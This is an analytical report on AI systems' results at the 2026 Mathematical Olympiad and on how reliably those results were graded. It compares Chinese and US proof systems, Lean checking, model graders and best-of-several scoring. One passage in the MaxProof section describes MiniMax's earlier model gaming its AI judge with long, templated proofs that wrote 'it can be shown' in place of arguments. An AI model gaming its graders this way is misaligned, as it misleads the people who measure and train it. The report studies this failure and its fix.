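The actor and the critic share all their parameters, so the model is meant to learn to judge while it learns to act. This avoids training a separate critic, but if the model's estimates of its own progress are too high, it will reward the wrong actions unless the final results correct those estimates often enough.

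The published evidence for TEMPO is thin. Van Weelie found only a chart caption, which reports that TEMPO's average score was 31.5% above the starting model's and 20.6% above that of GRPO, a widely used method without a critic. The caption doesn't give the number of runs or any measure of how much the results varied. The percentages are also relative, so a rise from 4 points to 5.3 would be an improvement of about 32%.

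There is even less evidence that TEMPO contributed to the perfect score. The comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments and doesn't involve proofs. 新浪科技 reports that Xiaohongshu's team classes Olympiad problems as short tasks with easily checked results. The team designed TEMPO for long tasks. 凤凰网 nevertheless cites the Olympiad result as an early success of the approach. The contest system clearly used self-critique, so it is reasonable to link the result to self-critique in general, but not to this training method.

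### Seed-Prover and DeepSeekMath-V2

Chinese teams had been working on Olympiad proofs for at least a year before the perfect scores. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which earned 30 official points in 2025, writes its proofs in Lean. In December 2025, ByteDance reported that a new version, Seed-Prover 1.5, had solved five of the six 2025 problems in 16.5 hours. Five correct solutions would earn 35 points, but the Lean checker confirmed these proofs, not the Olympiad's graders.

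DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes in ordinary prose. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) described it as an open-weight model with 685 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. He quoted DeepSeek's paper, which reports gold-level scores on the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Chinese olympiad and a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. These are DeepSeek's own results, not official ones. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach gold level on the 2025 IMO problems.

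Without Lean, DeepSeek needed another way to tell good proofs from bad. It trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, and added a second check on whether those faults were real. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for writing good proofs and for assessing them honestly. Like DeepSeek's system, dots-note-3.0 depends on a model that criticises its own work.

### MaxProof and the problem of persuasive proofs

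MaxProof is the best-documented of these systems. The Chinese company MiniMax published it in June 2026 with researchers at several universities. It is based on MiniMax-M3, a general-purpose model, and much of its design came from an earlier failure.

In that earlier project, MiniMax rewarded its previous model, M2, when a single AI judge rated its proofs highly. The scores rose for several hundred rounds of training, but the model was largely learning how to get high scores from the judge, not how to write better proofs. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to about 10,000. More than 80% of them followed the same template, with numbered steps and a section headed "Verification", even where the template made no sense. At the hardest points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of giving the argument.

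To find out how bad this was, Chen and colleagues had a second, stronger judge grade 30 proofs that had received perfect scores. It rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% wrong.

The second judge made mistakes too. One proof it rejected was for a 2010 IMO problem about six boxes with one coin in each. Contestants must decide whether certain moves can leave an enormous, exactly specified number of coins in the last box and none in the others. The model correctly answered yes, but its argument was worthless. The judge identified gaps in the argument but also stated that the answer was no. It assigned coins in boxes 1 to 6 weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 respectively, and asserted that no move changes the remainder when the total weight is divided by 2011.

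This is false, because one permitted move takes a coin from box 1 and puts two in box 2, which changes the total by −1 + 4 = 3 and therefore the remainder. Chen and colleagues still repeat the judge's answer as correct, so the percentages above may be somewhat off, though the training had clearly gone wrong.

For M3, MiniMax built a verifier that would rather reject a good proof than accept a bad one. It has four layers:

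1. Simple rules give a score of zero to proofs that are empty, unfinished, repetitive or too long.
2. A model removes stock openings, step headings and "Verification" sections, so that the layout cannot impress the judges.
3. Three judges score the proof from 0 to 7. Two use a marking scheme based on a reference solution, and the third looks for errors without one.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

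If the judges give 7, 7 and 2, the proof gets 2, although the average is above 5. Scoring a bad proof too high is much more harmful than scoring a good one too low, because the model will learn to write more like the bad proof, while the good one is usually just one lost example among many.

### Training M3 to write, check and repair

MiniMax trained M3 to write proofs on contest problems with human solutions. It first removed the problems that its previous model could solve reliably, along with any that closely resembled those in its tests. For each remaining problem, the model writes a group of proofs, and the training program compares each proof's reward R with the average of the group:

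A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If four proofs receive 7, 3, 2 and 0, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.55. The best proof then gets A ≈ 1.57 and the worst gets A ≈ −1.18. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the best proof and less likely to produce that of the worst. If all four proofs receive nearly the same reward, the program ignores the group, since the small differences are probably noise.

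The panel of outside judges would have taken seconds or tens of seconds per proof, which was too slow for use during a search, so MiniMax trained M3 to imitate it. M3 learned to analyse a proof, list its concrete errors and choose one of four verdicts, from no errors to fundamentally wrong. Finding the right errors made up 70% of its reward and giving the right verdict 30%, so a model that called every proof correct would receive little reward. The training examples took almost no extra work to produce, since the judges had already written their criticisms while M3 was learning to write proofs.

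MiniMax used the same records to train M3 to repair proofs. M3 received a flawed proof and a list of its errors, and wrote several corrections. MiniMax kept only the corrections in which the strict verifier found no errors, and trained the model further on those. Finally, it merged the three skills into one released model, which takes on a different role depending on its instructions.

### Searching for a proof

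For each problem, MaxProof has M3 write 32 proofs and check each one four times. A proof's score is the lowest of the four. The system then chooses up to four promising but dissimilar proofs and has M3 write two new versions of each. One, called PATCH, fixes the listed errors and keeps the rest. The other, called REWRITE, takes a different approach, which helps when the first one could not work. The system also gives M3 short summaries of the other attempts so that M3 can use their ideas and avoid their mistakes.

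The search lasts up to ten rounds but stops early once two proofs have perfect scores. It requires two in case the verifier was wrong about one. M3 then compares the four highest-scoring proofs in a tournament, voting three times on which proof in each pair is more correct, and the winner becomes the system's answer. The search can produce at most 112 proofs per problem, far fewer than the 384 that NVIDIA's system began with.

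MiniMax tested the system on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO, the US national olympiad. The table uses the paper's record of the best proof available at each stage.

| Contest and problem | Best of the first 32 proofs | Best after the search | Proof chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, Problem 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
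| Problem 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **35** | **35** |
| USAMO 2026, Problem 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Problem 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Problem 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Problem 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **36** | **40** | **36** |

On its own, with one attempt per problem, M3 scored 27 on the IMO and 26 on the USAMO. MaxProof raised these scores by 8 and 10 points. The single-attempt IMO score is higher than the score for the best of the first 32 proofs in the table, so the two were probably scored differently.

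The repairs clearly helped on the IMO problems. On Problem 4, the best proof stayed at 6 points for several rounds until a rewrite with a different combinatorial argument earned the seventh. On the USAMO, by contrast, the first 32 proofs already included enough good ones for 36 points, according to the table. This conflicts with the paper's notes on Problem 6, according to which the system reached full marks only in the fourth round. The search found a much better proof of Problem 2 in the eighth round, but the tournament chose one worth 2 points instead.

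The system failed differently on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. None of its proofs earned a point in any round, so it had nothing worth repairing. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of M3 itself.

The Olympiad's graders did not mark any of this. MiniMax had experts review the proofs it had chosen, and they agreed that every proof with 7 points was complete. They were less impressed with the style, because even on three fairly routine IMO problems, M3 worked through long lists of cases and did not find the idea that would have made the proof short.

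Chen and colleagues describe MiniMax as "followers chasing the frontier", and their results support that. On IMO-ProofBench, a test of proof writing, M3 without MaxProof scored 67.4, against 90.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. MiniMax's 35 points on the 2025 IMO matched the scores of Google DeepMind and OpenAI eleven months earlier, when the problems were new. MaxProof is good evidence that a Chinese company other than the two perfect scorers could design, debug and explain a system of this kind, but it gave no reason to expect two perfect scores a month later.

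### Dependence on US models, methods and chips

The systems may have learned from US models, which could be an objection to treating their perfect scores as a Chinese achievement. Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu has published enough about its training to confirm this or rule it out, but the Chinese papers show some ways such dependence can arise.

MiniMax relied heavily on outside models while training M3. These models scored its proofs, removed the standard phrases and provided the criticisms that M3 learned to imitate. Chen and colleagues call the judges "frontier" models but do not name them. Some may well have been American, since American developers led the field at the time, but this is a guess. The company does name GPT-5.4 as its judge for IMO-ProofBench, but it used that judge to measure the finished model, not to train it.

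Learning from a judge is also different from copying its proofs. Recognising a good proof is often easier than finding one, so a model may end up writing better proofs than its judge could. It may also learn to make errors that the judge misses. In the most direct copying on record, the American company NVIDIA trained its system on proofs by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The little that is known about Xiaohongshu's earlier practice suggests that it did not copy other models. According to The Decoder's *Rednote releases its first open-source LLM with a Mixture-of-Experts architecture*, the company trained its first major open model, dots.llm1, only on authentic internet text, without synthetic data. But dots3 is a later model family, and a company that starts with human text can still use other models' output when it trains for mathematics.

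The systems with published descriptions show no sign of having used US models while solving the problems. MaxProof used M3 for every role in its search, and Xiaohongshu says a single model wrote and checked its own proofs. Huawei has not identified the model behind its agent.

Published US research certainly played a part. MaxProof draws on OpenAI's work on training models to check mathematical reasoning, and Chen and colleagues say their search drew partly on the verification-and-refinement pipeline that Huang and Yang tested on US models in 2025. But MaxProof also builds on GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, and on MiniMax's own training method, CISPO. Xiaohongshu used GRPO as the baseline for TEMPO. At NVIDIA, Moshkov and colleagues in turn adopted DeepSeek's methods. Chinese and US researchers freely use each other's published work, and any laboratory could have read the same papers,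 so access to US publications does little to explain why two Chinese companies scored 42.

Dependence on the US would matter most for chips, which are also what the companies have disclosed the least about. dots studio's instructions for running dots3-note preview include an example with eight NVIDIA H100s, but these instructions are for users and do not establish which chips the company used for training or in the contest. Huawei designs its own AI chips and had an obvious reason to advertise them, but its announcement does not mention any. The perfect scores are therefore not evidence that Chinese developers can do without US chips.

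## Perfect scores reported by US developers

Two US companies, Anthropic and Axiom Math, reported in July 2026 that their systems had solved all six problems. Neither result was officially marked. To check the solutions, Anthropic used a panel of AI models and some human experts, and Axiom Math used the proof checker Lean. The only other major US developer known to have published a 2026 score for its own system is NVIDIA, which has an official score of 30.

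### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published Claude Opus 5's result on 24 July in the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic gave the model each problem and told it to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. The model had no tools, and no harness checked its drafts or sent them back for repair. It ran at its highest effort setting, decided how long to reason, and could produce at most 256,000 tokens per attempt.

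Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem, 24 in all. Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem and checked the schemes against published solutions. Three models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) then graded every solution separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed.

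Human experts also marked one solution to each problem and gave all six full marks, for a total of 42. Anthropic had decided in advance that the experts would mark the first of the four solutions in each packet. If staff had instead picked the most convincing one, the score would have reflected the model's best work rather than its typical work.

Anthropic reran any attempt that hit the token limit, using a lower effort setting, and one of the 24 solutions came from such a rerun. Under a strict limit, that attempt would have failed, and three of the four sets of six solutions would have scored 42 and the other 35, an average of 40.25. Anthropic does not say which problem was rerun or whether the experts marked the new solution.

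Opus 5 is very unlikely to have seen the solutions in training, because its knowledge cutoff is May 2026 and the students sat the exam in July. It also needed little computing by contest standards. Six attempts at the full token limit would use about 1.5 million tokens, compared with 707 million for NVIDIA's system. A token can require more computing on one model than on another, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold difference.

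Anthropic rates Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

### How reliable the 24 passes are

Four perfect scores are much better evidence of reliability than one. A system that solves 90% of problems would get all 24 right about 8% of the time, and one that solves 99% would do so about 79% of the time. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds after four perfect scores are about 10 to 1 in favour of the more reliable system, compared with less than 2 to 1 after one.

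The hard problems provide less data, because Opus 5 made only eight attempts at Problems 3 and 6 combined. Even so, a system with a 70% chance of success on each attempt would have only about a 6% chance of succeeding on all eight.

These figures are accurate only if the panel marked correctly, and NVIDIA's experience is a reason for doubt. Its jury of models, which also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, overrated the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. Anthropic's panel had the important advantage of marking schemes, which NVIDIA's jury lacked. But two of the Anthropic panel's three members were earlier Claude models, which may well miss the same kinds of error that Opus 5 makes.

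The human marks are most useful on Problems 3 and 6, where the experts approved one solution each. Only the panel judged the other 18 solutions, and six checks are too few to establish how often it errs. If one in five of the solutions it passed were wrong, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all six checked solutions were correct. The evidence is therefore strong for one set of six correct proofs and somewhat weaker for four sets.

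Anthropic has not named the experts who marked the proofs or said how many there were. It reports that they marked "according to the IMO rubric", which could mean the jury's marking schemes or just the scale from 0 to 7. The difference would hardly affect the score of a complete proof.

More importantly, the system card contains neither the exact prompt nor any of the proofs. A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* asked AI companies for both in 2025, because a few added words or examples in a prompt can make a problem much easier. Anthropic's description of its prompt does not suggest that it included such help, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

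### AxiomProver's proofs in Lean

Axiom Math posted AxiomProver's solutions to all six problems on about 17 July, several days before Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced their scores. Xiaohongshu's claim to be first can still be true, because the company claimed only the first perfect score by a large language model in the official grading process, according to its statement in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

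The solutions are written in Lean. The language's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, or can add an extra axiom, but one command shows whether a theorem depends on either. Anyone with the files can recheck the proofs.

A proof in Lean either passes or fails, with no partial credit. Nobody awarded the total of 42, so it is an inference from six complete proofs.

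The remaining risk is that the problem is mistranslated into Lean. Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that with a Lean proof, a mathematician would only need to understand the technical terms in the theorem's statement. But according to Axios, AxiomProver writes that statement itself, and a small mistake in it can go unnoticed.

In Problem 1, for example, the starting numbers on the blackboard are "not necessarily different". If the Lean version represented the blackboard as a set, which contains each number at most once, the theorem would not cover a board that starts with two 4s. This narrower theorem is still true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though the proof would not cover the whole original problem.

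The risk in translating Problem 3 into Lean is getting the order of play wrong. Liu has to mark the stick before he knows where Xiang will mark it. If the Lean version reversed this, Liu could respond to Xiang's marks. With one mark each, Xiang would do best to mark the middle. Liu would then halve one of the halves, leaving pieces of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and get 3/4 of the stick instead of 2/3, so in this case the wrong answer would reveal the mistake.

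Problem 3 also asks contestants to find the answer, but a Lean proof needs a definite statement to prove. If people put the formula 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) into that statement, they have already solved part of the problem for the system. If the system may fill in the answer itself, it could in principle define the answer as "the greatest total Liu can guarantee", which would make the theorem true by definition. Someone therefore has to check that the answer is an explicit formula and whether a person or the system found it.

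In 2025, the US startup Harmonic presented Lean proofs of five Olympiad problems. In *Harmonic*, a discussion opened by Meiburg (2025), Joseph Myers, who publishes Lean versions of Olympiad problems, asked whether the startup's system had received the problems in "easy mode", with the answers included. Myers (2025) had already argued in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that developers who report Lean results should all use the same version of each problem, and that those who don't deserve criticism for evading comparison. Myers also wrote conventions for translating problems into Lean, partly out of dissatisfaction that no documented public ones existed.

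Checking six statements is still far easier than marking six proofs, because a statement may take a few dozen lines and a proof many hundreds. The table illustrates the scale with figures from Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* for the first three problems.

| Putnam problem | Running time | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 minutes | 7 million | 652 |
| A2 | 185 minutes | 6 million | 556 |
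| A3 | 165 minutes | 8 million | 1,333 |

The longest of these proofs, for A3, concerns a two-player game, as does the Olympiad's Problem 3. Axiom Math (2026) reported being surprised that its system solved A3, because combinatorics had been a weak point for AI, and that it solved a geometry problem without a full geometry engine. The 2026 Olympiad also included a geometry problem, so six correct proofs would suggest real progress in about seven months.

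Axiom Math says it solved eight Putnam problems in time. Problem A2 alone took it longer than the three hours students had for each half of the paper, so the count apparently refers to the whole day.

It is unclear whether AxiomProver kept to the Olympiad's limit of four and a half hours a day. Its proofs appeared on about 17 July, so it could have spent up to two days on the first three problems and one day on the others. Extra time would not make its Lean proofs less correct, but would make its result less comparable with those of entrants who had to meet a deadline.

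### The other US developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harmonic, xAI and Meta have no known 2026 Olympiad score of their own. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both publicised scores of 35 in 2025, though three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers rather than the Olympiad's graders. On 23 July 2026, InternetUA said other laboratories might announce results within days.

One explanation is that the leading companies had moved on to harder mathematics and had little to gain from announcing a contest score. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) reported scores of up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench and described progress on PhD-level exercises. That month, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasted competition problems with research problems that only specialists can properly check. By October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* was presenting new results from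 an internal model.

A developer could equally have stayed silent because its score was disappointing. That is less likely for OpenAI, since InternetUA reported that an investor tried the problems on one of OpenAI's models and counted 42 points. The other four developers' silence is not evidence of either success or failure.

### Self-reported and official scores compared

| | Huawei and Xiaohongshu | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
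|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what judged the proofs | The Olympiad's graders | Three AI models for all 24, human experts for six | Lean |
| What was fixed in advance | The submission deadline | Which solutions the experts would mark | Unknown |
| Number of tries | One submission each, after an unknown number of internal attempts | Four per problem, with one solution from a rerun | Unknown |
| Published proofs | Problem 3 (Xiaohongshu), none (Huawei) | None in the system card | All six |
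| Can outsiders use the system? | Not the contest versions | Yes | Unknown |

The marking of the official scores is clearly more reliable than that of Anthropic's, because the Olympiad's graders had the jury's marking schemes, had just assessed hundreds of student solutions to the same problems and did not work for the companies. The official scores have a smaller advantage over Axiom Math's proofs. If the six Lean statements accurately express the problems, those proofs are at least as certain to be correct as any solution a human grader has approved.

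Anthropic has disclosed the most about how it ran its test, including the token limit, the effort setting, the number of solutions and a rerun. The accounts from Huawei and Xiaohongshu include no comparable details.

The strongest argument for Anthropic's result is that it measures the model itself. Opus 5 scored 42 as a general model working alone, so its score is a better guide to how it would handle other difficult proofs. The scores of the Chinese contest systems don't show how much the underlying models could do alone. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei made a similar point about his company's 2025 score. In a statement quoted by Willison, he emphasised that it came from general-purpose methods rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology".

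A company can run many tests and publish the one that went well. Official entrants had to submit their proofs before they knew the marks. Anthropic is not known to have publicly committed to the test beforehand, and few people would have noticed a missing IMO result, since it had used the US national olympiad for earlier Claude models. The system card does include tests on which Opus 5 lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 90.4% against 92.5%. But ARC-AGI-2 is a standard benchmark, so more people would have noticed if it had been left out.

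This objection is weaker than it first appears, because companies can also withhold poor official marks. Luck is also unlikely to explain 24 passes out of 24. A system that solves four problems in five would produce a perfect paper about once in four tries, but it would get 24 passes less than once in 200 repetitions of Anthropic's whole experiment. Lenient marking is a more serious concern than hidden reruns, and the six human marks only partly address it.

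The official scores are therefore stronger evidence that particular proofs deserved 42, while Anthropic's test shows more about what a model can do unaided. Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu has published a score for its model without the contest system, so the results do not show that the Chinese models are weaker than Opus 5. But the official perfect scores are hard to read as a Chinese lead, because Anthropic matched them within days using a model that it did not consider its best.

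Outsiders can also test Anthropic's claim, because Opus 5 is available to customers and its knowledge cutoff precedes the exam. Anyone with access can give it the six problems without tools and have the proofs marked.

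## Tests of Chinese and US models on the same six problems

In the months after the contest, several groups tested models that anyone can download or pay to use on the six problems. Some groups used the same procedure for Chinese and US models, which is fairer than comparing one company's official mark with another's self-reported result. Outsiders could not run the systems Huawei and Xiaohongshu used in the contest, so these tests compare general-purpose models from the two countries.

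### The first comparisons

Deedy Das, a venture capital investor, ran one of the earliest tests in July, giving the models the problems as Lean statements. The US models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 each scored a perfect 42. The next best model scored 28. Fable 5 took 2.5 hours and cost $51, GPT-5.6 Sol took 3.8 hours and cost $20, and Kimi K3 took 17.4 hours and cost $31. Reports differ on whether Das tested four models or seven.

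A wider test followed in August. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* compares two US models with six Chinese open-weight models, all running in Cline's coding tool. Cline gave each model the problem, told it to submit its strongest complete solution, and provided only a tool for submitting the answer. Cline also told the models not to use the internet and checked the run records for browsing.

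GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded every proof from 0 to 7 without being told which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, some of them written in Lean.

| Model | Country | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
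| Claude Fable 5 | US | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | China | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | China | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

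Every model except the small Qwen solved Problems 1, 4 and 5, so nearly all of the gap between the US and Chinese models comes from the other three. On Problems 2, 3 and 6, the two US models earned 41 of 42 possible points, and the six Chinese models earned 45 of 126. These totals make the Chinese models look weaker than a comparison of each country's best models would, because Cline chose two of the best US models but a broad range of Chinese ones.

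The marks look unusual for an Olympiad. Fourteen of the 48 are between 2 and 5, a range that the official graders used only once in 36 marks for the British team. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 21 points from three complete solutions and nine from partial credit on the other three problems. If official graders had given each of those three attempts a 0 or a 1, as they usually do for a proof without the main idea, its total would have been between 21 and 24, enough for bronze or a low silver. Its gold medal for 12 cents therefore depends on generous partial credit. The same applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, which have the same split of points.

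Cline published all the solutions, so anyone who doubts the marks can have them graded again.

### Keeping the best of several tries

Cline ran every model several times, without saying how many, and reported each model's best mark on each problem. It did this because the first round had exposed faults in how its tool handled some models' calls, and it wanted lost points to reflect the models rather than the tool. But taking the best of several tries raises totals even when the tool works perfectly.

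If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that four independent tries all fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 94%. With four tries at each of the six problems, the chance of solving all six is 0.9375⁶, or about 68%. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each try.

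The table applies this formula to three imaginary models, with 7 points for a solved problem and none for an unsolved one.

| Chance per try | Average score, one try | Average score, best of four | Chance of 42, one try | Chance of 42, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 | 24.8 | under 0.01% | 4% |
| 50% | 21.0 | 39.4 | 1.6% | 68% |
| 80% | 33.6 | 41.9 | 26% | 99% |

The method also narrows the score gap between good and middling models. The model that solves 80% of problems leads the one that solves half by nearly 13 points with one try, but by less than 3 with the best of four. Cline's totals may therefore understate GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the models below it.

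A harness also makes many attempts, but it has to choose which one to submit before anyone marks them, whereas Cline chose after seeing the marks. Choosing beforehand is much harder. MiniMax's system, for example, submitted a proof worth 2 points when it had also produced one worth 6.

The calculation assumes that each try is a fresh chance, which is often untrue on hard problems. Even sixteen tries are unlikely to produce a solution if p is close to zero. In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model make between 8 and 16 independent attempts at each of the 2026 problems, with Lean checking the results, and it solved only one problem.

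This makes Kimi K3's lost points in Cline's test more informative. A model with an even chance of solving each of Problems 2 and 6 would fail all four tries at both problems only once in 256 cases. If Cline gave Kimi K3 about four tries at each, the model probably had a much less than even chance on at least one of them under those conditions.

Taking the best mark also favors proofs that were graded too generously. If graders overrate a weak proof one time in five, four equally weak proofs have a 59% chance of receiving at least one inflated mark. How much this matters depends on how accurate model graders are.

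### How reliably models grade proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* Most of the team work at Huawei. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US national olympiad and planted errors in them, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. Each error corresponded to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two human experts graded the resulting 48 flawed solutions.

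The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two graders' marks and penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the difference in points, one 3-point disagreement counts as much as nine 1-point disagreements.

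The two experts reached 0.76. They gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. No model reached 0.70 in the main comparison, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53, since it had to work out a correct solution before judging another. Some small models did worse with the reference solution than without it, because they could not follow it.

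Grading each proof sixteen times and taking the most common mark helped only slightly. With a marking scheme, it raised agreement by about 5% in relative terms over a single grading. This is consistent with NVIDIA's results, in which the verifiers shared a blind spot that extra votes could not remove.

Models also differ greatly in how strictly they grade. With a marking scheme and sixteen votes, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.62 points too few on average, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.38 too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Kimi K2.5 2.15. Switching from the strictest to the most lenient of these four would therefore raise the average mark for the same proofs by nearly 3 points out of 7.

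Ospanov and colleagues propose a way to reduce such errors. A model first writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair these defences are, spending more effort on the marks that still look plausible. The method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess from 1.38 points to 0.34, but its typical error was still about 2 points.

These figures probably make grading look worse than it was in Cline's test. The planted errors were subtle, and the team chose the target marks at random, so the set contained many proofs that deserved partial credit. Real contest solutions are more often plainly right or plainly incomplete. Cline's two main graders were also newer than the four models with published biases. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 come from the same two companies as the models they ranked first and second, and hiding the authors'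 names does not stop a grader from favouring a familiar style of argument.

A rough calculation suggests that grading error could account for part of the smaller differences in Cline's table. In the experiment with planted errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the smallest typical error of the four models with sixteen votes, at about 2.1 points. If three doubtful marks each carry an independent error of that size, the total carries an error of about 3.7 points. A score of 30 is therefore not enough to establish that a model deserved at least 29, and even the five-point gap between Kimi K3 and the two DeepSeek models could be partly due to grading. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 and GLM 5.2's 21 is much too large to explain this way.

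### Why Kimi K3 scores 35 in one test and 42 in others

In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, researchers at Tsinghua University, NVIDIA and several other institutions gave four models Axiom Math's Lean versions of the 2026 problems. A problem counted as solved only if Lean accepted a complete proof of the original statement, so the test needed no graders. Each model first worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then in the researchers' own harness, HOA.

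In HOA, one session (the worker) writes a proof, and another (the reviewer) compares it with the problem and reports any faults. The reviewer does not see the worker's reasoning and cannot edit the proof, so it is less likely to adopt the worker's mistakes or repair them without reporting them. The worker can also look up lemmas from earlier accepted proofs. A separate program checks the proof in Lean and verifies that the theorem has not changed. If any check fails, the worker tries again using the criticisms.

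GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems in both Codex and HOA. Kimi K3 solved four in Codex and six in HOA. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four in each, and GLM-5.3 solved two in Codex and four in HOA.

Kimi K3's results are more consistent than the totals suggest. Its 35 points in Cline's test came from four complete solutions, worth 28 points, and seven points of partial credit. Under pass-or-fail grading it would have scored 28, the same as four solved problems in Codex. So the model solves about four problems in a simple setting and all six when it repeatedly receives feedback on its errors.

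Kimi K3 also had far more resources in Das's test, where its run cost $31, compared with $5.13 in Cline's. The run took 17.4 hours, nearly twice the nine hours students have over both days. A model that can run Lean can also check whether its proof is complete. Kimi K3 had no such check in Cline's test, so it could submit an incomplete proof of Problem 2 without detecting the gap.

Answers included in the Lean statements cannot explain Kimi K3's higher scores. Including the answer can make a problem easier, and the Lean statement may do this for Problem 3, but Kimi K3 had already solved that problem in prose for Cline. It lost its points on Problems 2 and 6, where the original text gives the result to be proved.

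Another worry is that the agents could have copied Axiom Math's proofs, which had been online since about 17 July. Das's runs are hard to check for this without their records. The HOA results are somewhat reassuring, because three of the four models still missed problems in Codex and two missed some in HOA. The researchers used the latest contest to avoid leaks, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination of the closed models.

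Codex may also have put the Chinese models at a disadvantage, since OpenAI built it for its own models. On 50 undergraduate contest problems in Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3 solved without tools to 46 in Codex, while Kimi K3 went from 1 to 4. With HOA's workflow, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 and Kimi K3 solved 47. These figures are provisional, according to the paper, but Kimi K3's jump from 4 to 47 suggests that it had much of the necessary mathematical ability and made poor use of Codex, the simpler tool.

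### The same models in another harness

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* compares harnesses on written proofs. Its scores come from a companion study by Adib Hasan, Akashnil Dutta and Tarik Adnan Moon, who also helped develop AutoFyn. They ran each of five models in its provider's web interface, its provider's coding agent and AutoFyn.

The marking was stricter than Cline's. A proof received 7 only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A leading model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. The marking and reviews took place after the runs ended, so AutoFyn could not use the marks to improve its answers.

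AutoFyn works in rounds, each starting with a fresh session. The model reads a saved record of what earlier rounds established, what failed and which proof is the best so far. Agents with different roles then look for approaches, plan, write and review. At the end of the round, AutoFyn condenses the results into the saved record and discards the conversation. This keeps an early mistake from staying in the model's context for hours and influencing later work.

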